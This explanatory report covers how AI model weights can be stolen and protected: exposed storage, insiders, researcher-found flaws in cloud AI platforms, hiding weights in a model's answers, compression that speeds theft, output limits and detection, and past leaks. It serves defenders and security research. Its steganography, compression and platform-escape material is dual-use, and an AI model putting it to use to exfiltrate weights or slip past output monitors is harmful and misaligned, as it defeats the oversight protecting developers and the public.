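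Neither company reports that anyone else used the link to reach the private files. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because owners can see who uses such links only if they have turned on logging for the account. Trend Micro, another security company, found overly permissive links in 2023 that could have let attackers replace Microsoft's PC Manager program with a malicious version. Trend Micro presents this as a possible attack rather than an actual one, and Microsoft has since resolved the problem.

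### Backups and snapshots

A backup has the same contents as the original but may have different permissions. A developer might restrict a checkpoint to one training job and a few engineers, then send a nightly copy to a bucket that the whole operations team can read. According to RAND, Uber kept database backups containing user data outside its main systems, in a less secure environment, and attackers exploited them. Backups of employees' computers carry a further risk because they also copy any credentials stored on them, as Microsoft's did.

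An attacker who can restore a backup to a new location and open the result can read the weights without access to the live checkpoint. The owner can prevent this by giving backups the same restrictions as the originals and requiring a second person to approve any restoration to an unusual location.

RAND also warns about copies the security team does not know about, such as checkpoints left over from training or a temporary copy a researcher forgot to delete. The feasibility score for insecure copies rises from 3 for criminal groups to 5 for states, probably because finding a forgotten copy mostly takes time and staff. An inventory that lists an owner and a deletion date for every copy makes such files easier to find and remove.

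Snapshots can leave the owner's control without anyone downloading a file. Cloud services let customers share a snapshot with another account, for instance to move a system between departments. The recipient can create a new disk from the snapshot and attach it to their own machine. An administrator of that machine can override the disk's file permissions, and the original owner's monitoring does not cover the machine.

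To steal weights this way, an attacker needs a credential with permission to share or copy snapshots, and backup software may well have one. An administrator can also expose a snapshot by accident, by sharing it with the wrong account or making it public. The owner can prevent both by blocking sharing outside a list of approved accounts and encrypting snapshots with a key that other accounts cannot use. An alert for every new share can help the security team catch any that these controls fail to block.

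None of RAND's examples of insecure copies involves model weights or a cloud snapshot. In one, a thief stole a laptop onto which an employee had copied personal data on 17.5 million US veterans and military personnel.

### Deleted files that remain in storage

Deleting a checkpoint often leaves the data recoverable. Many owners set their object store to keep older versions of files, so that a mistaken deletion does not destroy months of work. A delete request then only hides the current version, and anyone with permission to read older versions can still fetch it.

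Overwriting has the same effect. Suppose a training job saves a 5.7 TB checkpoint once a day under the same name, and the store keeps old versions for 30 days. About 170 TB of older checkpoints will build up behind what looks like a single file.

Backups and snapshots follow their own deletion schedules, so they survive when someone deletes the live file. Some backup systems also have a lock that prevents anyone, including administrators, from deleting a copy before a set date. The lock is a good defence against extortionists who destroy a company's backups before demanding a ransom, but it doesn't stop a thief who only wants to read the backup. It also prevents the owner from removing a copy that turns out to be poorly protected.

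Expiry rules solve much of the problem if they apply to old versions and backups as well as live files. Owners can also destroy the encryption key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including locked copies. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

### Shared file systems in training clusters

Machines in a training cluster often share a file system, which works like one large drive that all of them can open. In a common set-up, each machine labels its requests with a user ID, which the file system does not verify. An attacker with full control of one machine may therefore be able to read the files of every team on the cluster.

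Attackers can get that control through the software that runs the cluster. RAND reports that vulnerabilities in Ray, a program many leading AI companies use to spread work over many machines, let attackers compromise models, access sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Attackers also got a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. The package extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. RAND does not report that either attack led to the theft of a private model's weights.

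If developers give each project its own section of the file system and require every job to authenticate with its own credential, a compromised job can read only its own project's checkpoints. Keeping the cluster's control software off the public internet blocks attackers' most direct route in, and approving packages before installation reduces the risk from malicious ones.

### Insiders

An insider may not have to defeat any technical control, because their job already gives them permission to read the weights. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND estimates that the most capable attackers in the criminal-group class have a 60–80% chance of succeeding with bribery, and the same chance with extortion. It gives criminal groups at most a 20% chance of placing a trained candidate inside the company, and top state operations more than 80%.

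Recruiters don't need to admit whom they work for. As RAND explains, they can tailor their story to the employee's beliefs, so someone who wants the company to be more open might think the files are going to a transparency campaign. Ana Montes, who worked in US intelligence, spied for Cuba for well over a decade after recruiters approached her because she opposed US policy in Central America.

People with legitimate access have also been behind the best-known leaks of weights. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks apparently came from people outside the company who had received the files with the developer's permission.

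The most direct control is to let fewer people read the files. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The narrow interface that RAND suggests would resolve part of this conflict, because many researchers would no longer need the files. Requiring a second person to approve each export makes it harder for those who still need them to act alone, and monitoring can reveal unusual downloads.

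RAND stresses that much insider risk comes from people who mean no harm. An automatic limit on the scope and lifetime of sharing links would have prevented Microsoft's 38 TB exposure, while background checks would not have.

### Suppliers and cloud hosts

Attackers can reach a developer's data through another company, even if the developer manages its own credentials perfectly. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login tokens for Microsoft's email service and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. Stronger passwords would not have helped these customers, who relied on Microsoft to issue tokens only to real users. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers. RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies.

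Neither attack is known to have exposed model weights, but a host that stores or runs a model is trusted in a similar way. Its administrators control the machines, and flaws in its AI platform may expose one customer's files to another. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, argues that training clusters tend to be more tightly controlled than serving systems. To reach users everywhere, developers use rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and each location needs the same finished weights for long periods.

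The developer can keep the encryption keys outside the host's control, but this protects only the stored files, since the serving machine must decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing could also protect the weights while the model runs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, although in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use.

A simpler precaution is to give each supplier only what it needs. A serving host needs the finished weights, often compressed, but not resumable checkpoints or unreleased models. If the developer keeps those elsewhere, a breach at the host cannot expose them.

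## How do model registries and cloud AI platforms expose weights?

Many companies train and run their models on managed AI platforms such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker, which are cloud services that supply the chips and do most of the administration. These platforms need permission to read the customer's model files. Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly found ways for someone else's code to use that permission.

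Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what happens when a customer uploads a model to Vertex AI:

1. The customer's program copies the model files to a staging bucket, a holding area in the object store.
2. The platform adds the model to its registry, which points to the stored files.
3. When the customer deploys the model, a service account that Google manages, known as a service agent, reads the files.
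4. The service agent loads them onto a serving machine in a tenant project, an area that Google owns and uses to run the service for the customer.

The serving machine then answers requests under another service account. Training jobs also run in a tenant project, under a service agent that reads the data from the customer's buckets. The tuned model ends up in the registry. An attacker whose code runs under one of these accounts can read whatever that account can read, without stealing an employee's password.

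### Why running a model can mean running its code

Files that hold model weights can also contain code. Python's pickle format, for many years the usual way to save a model, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the computer follows those instructions when it loads the file. Anyone who can alter the file can add their own instructions, which run before the software has checked that the file contains a model.

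Some models come in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Whoever builds the container decides what the program does. Training jobs are also programs, because customers need to specify how to process their data and adjust the model.

A platform that accepts models or training jobs from the public routinely runs strangers' code. Its security depends on what that code can reach from inside the platform, such as files, networks and credentials.

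### How a training job and a deployed model broke out of their limits

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI. Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty published the research in November 2024, according to The Hacker News (2024). They tested both flaws in their own project.

One flaw was in custom training jobs. A user needed only one permission to start a job, but the job ran under a service agent with far broader permissions. By default, the agent could list every service account in the project, read and change every storage bucket, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The researchers submitted a job containing their own code, and the code took over the agent's credentials.

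Google's system checked whether the user could start a job, then ran the job with the agent's permissions instead of the user's. An employee barred from a bucket of checkpoints could therefore have read them by starting a job, a technique called privilege escalation. The researchers also used the agent's access to download some of Google's internal software, but could not tell how far that access extended.

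The other flaw concerned deployed models. In the researchers' scenario, an attacker posts a malicious model in a public repository, and an unsuspecting data scientist imports and deploys it. To test this, the researchers altered a model to run their program on deployment. The program ran under the serving account, which had read-only access.

The account's read access covered the whole tenant project, not just the model it was serving, and this was enough for the researchers to download every model deployed from their test project.

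They also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google had disabled the export button for tuned language models, but it kept the adapter files in a bucket that the serving account could read, so a program could still copy them directly from storage.

An adapter works only with the base model it was made for. *ModeLeak* does not report that the researchers obtained the weights of Google's own base models, without which they could not have run the tuned versions elsewhere. An adapter for an open-weight model would be more useful to a thief, who could download the base model.

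The experiment showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to steal the other models in a Google customer's project, but the customer first had to deploy the malicious model. It did not show that one customer could reach into another's project without that step.

Google fixed "these specific issues" before Unit 42 published, but Unit 42 gives no details of the fixes. Unit 42 advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, to keep testing separate from production, and to check every model before deployment. Separate projects are particularly useful because a malicious program running in a project with only one model has no others to steal.

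### Further flaws in Vertex AI in 2026

In spring 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents (programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks). Each AI agent ran under a service agent that could, by default, read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The researchers deployed a malicious AI agent to obtain the service agent's credentials, which gave them the same access.

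The credentials also let the researchers download private Google software, but would not have let them tamper with it. Google told them that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering the software images used in production.

Google changed how customers deploy agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, which they can limit to the files the deployed agent needs, but this protects only the customers who switch.

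*Pickle in the Middle* describes a more serious flaw, because the attacker needed no access to the victim's project and did not have to persuade anyone to import a model. Google's upload software chose a predictable name for the staging bucket. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could claim the name first. The software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

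At that point, an attacker would already have the weights. Hadad then replaced the uploaded file with a malicious one, which ran when the customer deployed it. More than a year after *ModeLeak*, the serving account could again read files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights.

The attack worked only if the customer had not named a staging bucket and the default bucket did not yet exist in that region. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of anyone using the attack.

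Google made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check on 15 April. Both changes are in the upload software that customers install, so customers with an old version have to update it. The changes prevent the hijacking, but they do not limit what the serving account can read if malicious code gets in another way.

### Separation between customers at three other platforms

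In 2024, Wiz published studies of three platforms on which many customers share machines or internal systems: Hugging Face; Replicate, which hosts models for other companies; and SAP AI Core, the software company SAP's AI service. In each test, Wiz's researchers started as ordinary customers and ran their own code on the platform. All three companies have since fixed the flaws the researchers found.

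Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face as a private model. The platform scanned such files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them. The model's code assumed the identity of the machine it ran on and read secrets belonging to the shared cluster.

Accounts differ on how much access Wiz gained. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that Wiz was able to access and edit customers' private models. In its write-up, which SC Media dates to 4 April 2024, Wiz demonstrates access to the secrets and says they could have led to other customers' models.

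Hugging Face also had a flaw in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. Spaces stored the applications it built in an internal registry shared by many customers, and any customer's build could download or overwrite other customers' software.

At Replicate, each model ran next to a trusted program called "director", which passed requests and answers between the model and the rest of the platform. Director shared a network with the model and its internal traffic was unencrypted, so a malicious model could interfere with a central queue that held many customers' requests. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* concludes that an attacker could have read and altered prompts and answers and sent queries to private models. This would have given the attacker unauthorised use of hosted models, but not their weights.

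*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that Replicate's staff knew they needed to encrypt the traffic but believed other network restrictions gave them time to do it. They had missed that director and the model shared a network.

SAP's platform let customers run training code by design but tightly restricted the code's network access. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the researchers bypassed that restriction and found several internal services that required no password. Shared drives held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer. An administrative tool let the researchers give themselves full control of the cluster.

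With that control, an attacker could have stolen other customers' models and the credentials they had stored for outside services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. A breach at SAP could therefore have spread to checkpoints that customers kept elsewhere. Wiz demonstrated this with the credentials from its own account. Wiz blames SAP's assumption that anything on the internal network could be trusted.

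| Platform | Boundary that failed | Were private models reachable? | Did anyone exploit it? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Between a customer's model and the cluster's secrets; between customers' applications | Potentially, including their files | The company does not say | Hugging Face resolved the issues and strengthened the separation of areas that run models |
| Replicate | Between a customer's model and the trusted program next to it | Attackers could query them but not copy them | Replicate found no evidence of it | Replicate removed models' privileged network access on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted their internal traffic by 20 February |
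| SAP AI Core | Between a training job and the internal network | Yes, with datasets and credentials | Wiz says that no customer data was compromised | SAP's first fix came on 16 February 2024, but Wiz got around it; SAP fixed everything by 15 May |

The studies show that these attacks were possible. They are not evidence that anyone stole weights this way.

### The same causes in 2025 and 2026

Shared infrastructure continued to cause problems, partly because many AI platforms use the same software. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a program that escapes from its container can reach other customers' containers. The Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects containers to Nvidia's chips, had a flaw that allowed such an escape.

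In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) described using this flaw on two platforms. At Replicate, they found the password to the central queue and could again read and interfere with customers' requests. At the cloud company DigitalOcean, they obtained credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which made customers' secrets, source code and models accessible. They worked with both companies and Nvidia to fix the problems.

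Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported another escape vulnerability in the same toolkit in July 2025, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, which Nvidia has also fixed. A malicious customer could have used it to take full control of a shared machine and steal every other customer's models there. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, which gives each customer a simulated computer with its own operating system. Developers who rent whole machines are less exposed because no other customers run code on them.

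Default settings also remain a weakness. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) covers a survey by the security company Tenable, which found that 90.5% of organisations that had set up SageMaker had at least one notebook, an interactive workspace for writing and running code, with root access switched on, as it was by default. Root access gives full control of the notebook's machine, which makes tampering easier. It does not by itself give access to a bucket of weights, which depends on the permissions of the notebook's service account. The figure also does not show how many of its notebooks each organisation left with root access on.

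Amazon had to fix a different SageMaker problem three times in 2026. SageMaker's software signs stored files with a secret key so that it can check them for changes before running them. The method, HMAC, uses the same key to create and check signatures, so anyone who obtains the key can forge a signature.

The key appeared in plain text in three places. In February, *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported it in the descriptions of training jobs. In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reported it in the descriptions of models and the services running them. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported it in the descriptions of pipelines, the automated steps that prepare data and train models. The May bulletin also disclosed that one serving program had loaded pickle files without checking any signature.

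To use an exposed key, an attacker needed permission to view the description and replace the stored file, so these flaws were most useful to an insider or someone who had already stolen a credential. The flaws let the attacker run code rather than copy weights directly, but the code would have the job's permissions, which often include reading a model.

Amazon's September fix for the newer version of its software creates signatures with a private key that stays on the customer's computer and checks them with a public key that can't create them. Customers also have to update their existing pipelines, because the stored definitions still contain the old key. Models built with the software affected in May could also keep the exposed key until customers rebuild them.

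Long-lived tokens can give access to a registry even when the platform has no flaw. One company's Hugging Face token, which Wiz found in deleted code, gave such access. The same company also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker that records the settings and results of training runs, and those keys exposed training data.

Wiz does not report that the keys exposed weights, but engineers can also store checkpoints in such trackers. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions limit the damage here too. A company whose token leaks needs to revoke it, because the token stays valid after the code containing it is deleted.

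### What safer file formats solve

Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, stores only weights and a short block of descriptive metadata, and loading a file does not run code from it. The training library PyTorch now loads only weights by default and restricts the functions that a pickle file can call.

If Hugging Face had accepted only safetensors files, Wiz could not have begun its attack with a malicious pickle file. A safer format would also have blocked the malicious file in *Pickle in the Middle*, though the attacker would still have received the customer's model. It would not have affected the attacks in *ModeLeak*, at Replicate or at SAP, where the researchers put their code in a container or a training job.

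Pickle remains common because it is familiar and easy to use. Hugging Face considered banning it but kept it, with scans and warnings, while encouraging users to switch to other formats. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in an Nvidia library that could let an attacker's code run with full control of the machine when someone loads a checkpoint. Girnus regards the reliance on pickle as an endemic problem in AI software.

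Models in a safe format can still be dangerous if the software that uses them treats metadata as code. In January 2026, Unit 42 described this flaw in three libraries, one from Nvidia, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university. Two of them worked only with safetensors files. The libraries let a model's metadata specify the functions needed to set it up but did not restrict these to harmless ones, so an attacker could hide a program in the metadata.

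The developers fixed all three libraries by restricting which functions or classes the metadata can name. Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025. It found more than 100 libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which relied on the same configuration tool as the vulnerable ones. Any of these could be vulnerable if it doesn't handle metadata safely.

No file format prevents theft by someone who has permission to read the file. Safetensors files are safer to open than pickle files, but just as easy to copy. A company that wants to try an unfamiliar model can protect its other weights by running the model in a separate project, under a service account that can read only that model's files, on a machine without internet access.

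## Can large weight files be copied out before anyone stops it?

Model weights are far larger than passwords or source code, which can leave a network in seconds. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that this size might make weights much easier to secure. If the owner limits how much data can leave the machines that hold a model, even an intruder who controls those machines has to take the weights out slowly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network. Anthropic also described the size of its weights as a security advantage in May 2025, when it reported its first limits on outgoing data.

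The time a thief needs depends on two numbers:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ available bandwidth

The 16-bit weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 GB, or 6.48 trillion bits. Copying them takes 1.8 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 7.5 days at 10 megabits per second. If the thief can first compress the file 16-fold, the slower transfer takes about 11 hours.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
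|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumable checkpoint | 5,670 GB | 52.5 days | 12.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| 16-bit weights | 810 GB | 7.5 days | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 8-bit weights | 405 GB | 3.8 days | 54 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 16-bit weights, compressed 16-fold | 51 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes | 41 seconds |

The relevant bandwidth is the rate the thief can sustain without being cut off, which may be far below the cable's capacity.

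### Hiding weights in a model's answers

A company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to customers. Greenblatt expected this outgoing data to be manageable because text takes up little space. If a developer's best model generated vastly more text than it was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore thought that a model's lifetime output would probably be at most a few factors of ten larger than the model itself. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

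Later estimates suggest that upload limits offer less protection. *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. A limit on outbound data just high enough for that traffic would let an intruder copy out the whole model in a day. One commenter objected that the intruder would have to use all the bandwidth meant for customers, and that somebody would notice if every request failed for 24 hours.

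A careful intruder would hide pieces of the weights in the model's normal answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can react, for instance because 10,000 servers each leak a small part of the model. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to step in. If it takes months or years, the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it.

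To slow thefts, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had a trusted server repeat the model's calculations with the same random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Words the model would not have chosen may be carrying hidden data. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found the earlier alarm rule unreliable and developed a better one, though it still misses some very slow leaks.

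The 200-day estimate is based on the thief moving the full 1 TB. With 16-fold compression, the same theft would take about 12 days.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model has to work quickly for every word of every answer, so they can't use methods that take a lot of work to undo. A thief can use those methods, because they only have to decompress the model once, on their own machines, and can take days to do it. The thief can also repair much of the damage from compression with a little extra training, and the repaired model can go back to its full size because it no longer has to be sent over the network.

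*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024) reported that this freedom allows up to 16-fold compression. The fuller study, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), reported 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs".

They compressed two small Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, then briefly retrained them. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and with log loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

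| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 3.16 |
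| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The 16-fold claim is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold compression. The compressed model's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but its log loss rose enough that it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. When AQLM, a leading method for compressing models to run efficiently, was used to reach the same size, the model scored no better than guessing. On the larger model, AQLM did about as well as the new method at 5-fold and 7-fold compression, so the new method's advantage for a thief appeared only at stronger compression.

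The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. It was also retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so the experiment does not show whether its size or the shorter retraining caused the loss.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B up to 160-fold and found that the restored weights were still numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the resources to test whether the model could still answer questions. The highest compression for which they published a test score was 28-fold, which lowered the small model's score by 8 points. Within one family of models, larger models were easier to compress by the same numerical measure. This is a reason to worry about leading models, but only testing one would show whether it still works after such compression.

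Retraining would probably be affordable. A billion tokens is about 0.01% of the amount the Qwen developers used for training. Training a model the size of Llama 3 405B on that many tokens would take around 1,700 H100-hours, or less than $6,000 at the median rental price. Nobody has shown that a billion tokens would be enough for a model that large.

Defenders can also compress the text a model sends out. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that a language model adapted to the subject can losslessly compress chat answers to 9% of their size. The owner could then set the limit on outgoing data 11 times lower, which would cancel most of what a thief gains by compressing the weights 14-fold.

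### What compression does to the time needed

To estimate transfer times, Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The intruder hides data in the answers to accounts they control, while the owner inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as customers need. Their formula is:

days = (model size in bits ÷ compression) ÷ (bits per user per day × accounts × share of the data that can be hidden)

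They assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, roughly the size they assume for GPT-4. The intruder controls up to 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of the assumed daily users, and can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The formula gives the following times at these upper limits.

| What each user receives per day | No compression | 16-fold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 1 year | 6 months |
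| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

The study's main finding, that compression cuts a theft from months to days, applies to a service that sends text and images. If the service sends only text, the theft still takes half a year with 32-fold compression. If it also sends video, the size of the weights offers little protection even without compression.

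If the chance of detection each day is *p*, the intruder's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*) raised to the power of the number of days the theft takes. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which favors the intruder. At that rate, 32-fold compression raises the chance of success on the text-only service from 0.2% to 83%. If *p* were 5%, the compressed theft would almost certainly fail on the text-only service but would have an 83% chance of success on the service with images.

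The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 instead of 200,000, every theft takes 100 times as long, so the four-day theft takes about a year. The model also keeps *p* fixed however much data the intruder moves, and ignores the computing work of compressing the weights on the owner's servers, which might raise an alarm. It treats a partial copy of the weights as nearly worthless, although RAND warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities.

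In 2024, RAND advised owners to allow for compression by assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the files in memory. For SL4, it suggests capping all outgoing data at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying out the uncompressed weights would take 20 years, but 16-fold compression would cut this to 15 months and 100-fold compression to about ten weeks.

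For an 810 GB model, such a cap would allow about 40 GB of output a year, far too little for a busy public service. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on hardware that caps outgoing data, but calls for other controls if the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

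### Defences that change the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways to alter the weights themselves. The first was to train the model further so that its weights would be harder to compress. After 100 million tokens of this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 3–10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy.

Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement. They recovered a working layer with only tens of training steps, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder. Adding random noise made the attacker's reconstruction nearly 50% less accurate but also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%. Brown and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to filter out such simple noise.

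Brown and colleagues had the most success with a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records when and where the owner deployed that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read the full label after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less training than the billion tokens they used to repair the compressed Qwen model, and they did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. The watermark does not prevent theft, but if a stolen copy turns up, the owner can use the label to identify which site to investigate.

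Changing the layout of the data centre may help more. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images, speech and video, and strictly limiting the data that passes between them. An intruder on the language model's servers would then need as long to copy out the weights as if the service produced only text, even if customers receive video.

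### Downloading from a store built for large files

These estimates apply to a thief who has to send the weights out through a channel meant for answers. A checkpoint store, by contrast, is built to deliver very large files quickly. At 1 gigabit per second, a training job would take 12.6 hours to load a 5.7 TB checkpoint. If 16,000 H100s sat idle during that time, each restart would cost about $680,000 at the median rental price. Owners therefore have a strong reason to make their stores much faster than 1 gigabit per second.

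If a model store accepts requests from the internet, a thief with a valid credential can download the weights as fast as their connection allows. The store is built to send whole files, so the thief doesn't need to hide the weights in other data or spread the download across thousands of accounts. Even without compression, about 800 gigabytes of 16-bit weights would take only 11 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second. A sudden large download may trigger an alarm, but training jobs also make large downloads, and the alarm helps only if someone can cut off the thief before the download finishes.

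Attackers can copy data to another account at the same cloud provider, a method described in *Transfer Data to Cloud Account*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The transfer can stay on the provider's internal network, so a defender who watches only for large outbound transfers may miss it. Attackers have made backups of victims' cloud machines and moved them to their own accounts this way, although the entry does not mention model weights.

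Monitoring the provider's activity logs is more likely to catch these transfers than monitoring traffic volume. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists events to look for, including changes to who may use a snapshot, copies of snapshots and new access rules on a bucket. An alert on such a change can reach the security team before much data has moved.

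Large file size protects stored checkpoints only if the owner puts the store behind the same output limit as the servers and refuses requests that bypass it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 requirements for isolated storage and hardware-limited output, though a more specialised service might.

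## Which model weights have leaked, and were any trained on H100 chips?

Five cases make up most of the public record of leaked model weights. Intruders stole an image model from the start-up NovelAI in 2022. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA, apparently after receiving it with Meta's permission, and in early 2024 a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model known as Miqu. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared online at most a few days before their developers released the weights for anyone to download.

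Of the models involved in reported leaks, only Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss are known to have been trained on H100s. The full weights of Llama 3.1 405B apparently leaked about a day before release. Details of gpt-oss leaked four days before release, but there is no good evidence that its weights did. Nobody has publicly documented a case where a model known to have been trained on H100s was stolen from storage.

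| Model | Date | What got out | Route | Who confirmed it | Training chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's anime image model | October 2022 | Weights and training code | Intruders | The owner, in takedown notices | Not disclosed |
| LLaMA (Meta) | March 2023 | Weights of all four sizes | Apparently an approved recipient | Users who ran the files | A100 |
| Miqu (Mistral) | January 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee | Mistral's chief executive | Not disclosed |
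| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Apparently the full weights | Unclear, possibly a repository left public | Press and newsletter reports only | H100 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Name, size and design | Repositories that somebody later deleted | Users who saw the files | H100 |

### A theft by intruders: NovelAI

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a website that generates stories and, since 3 October 2022, anime-style images. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, report that hackers attacked its server on 6 October. The hackers released the image model and its training code. The files spread by peer-to-peer sharing, in which each downloader can pass them on to others, so NovelAI had no central server to shut down.

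NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), confirmed the loss eight weeks later in a notice asking GitHub to take down one user's repository. The repository linked to the leaked software and contained a copy of part of NovelAI's server code. Anlatan wrote that it had caught this user distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. It also listed 23 forks (copies of the repository made by other users) and swore under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate. Anlatan also complained to Google about a notebook that spread "leaked checkpoint" files, according to a notice quoted in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a post on Hugging Face.

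How the intruders got in is unclear. Zhang and colleagues refer to an attack on a server, while Anlatan says the original code was in a private repository that the GitHub user had no permission to open. The weights may or may not have been stored with the code. If a company keeps its weights and code in separate stores with separate credentials, an intruder has to break into both stores to steal both.

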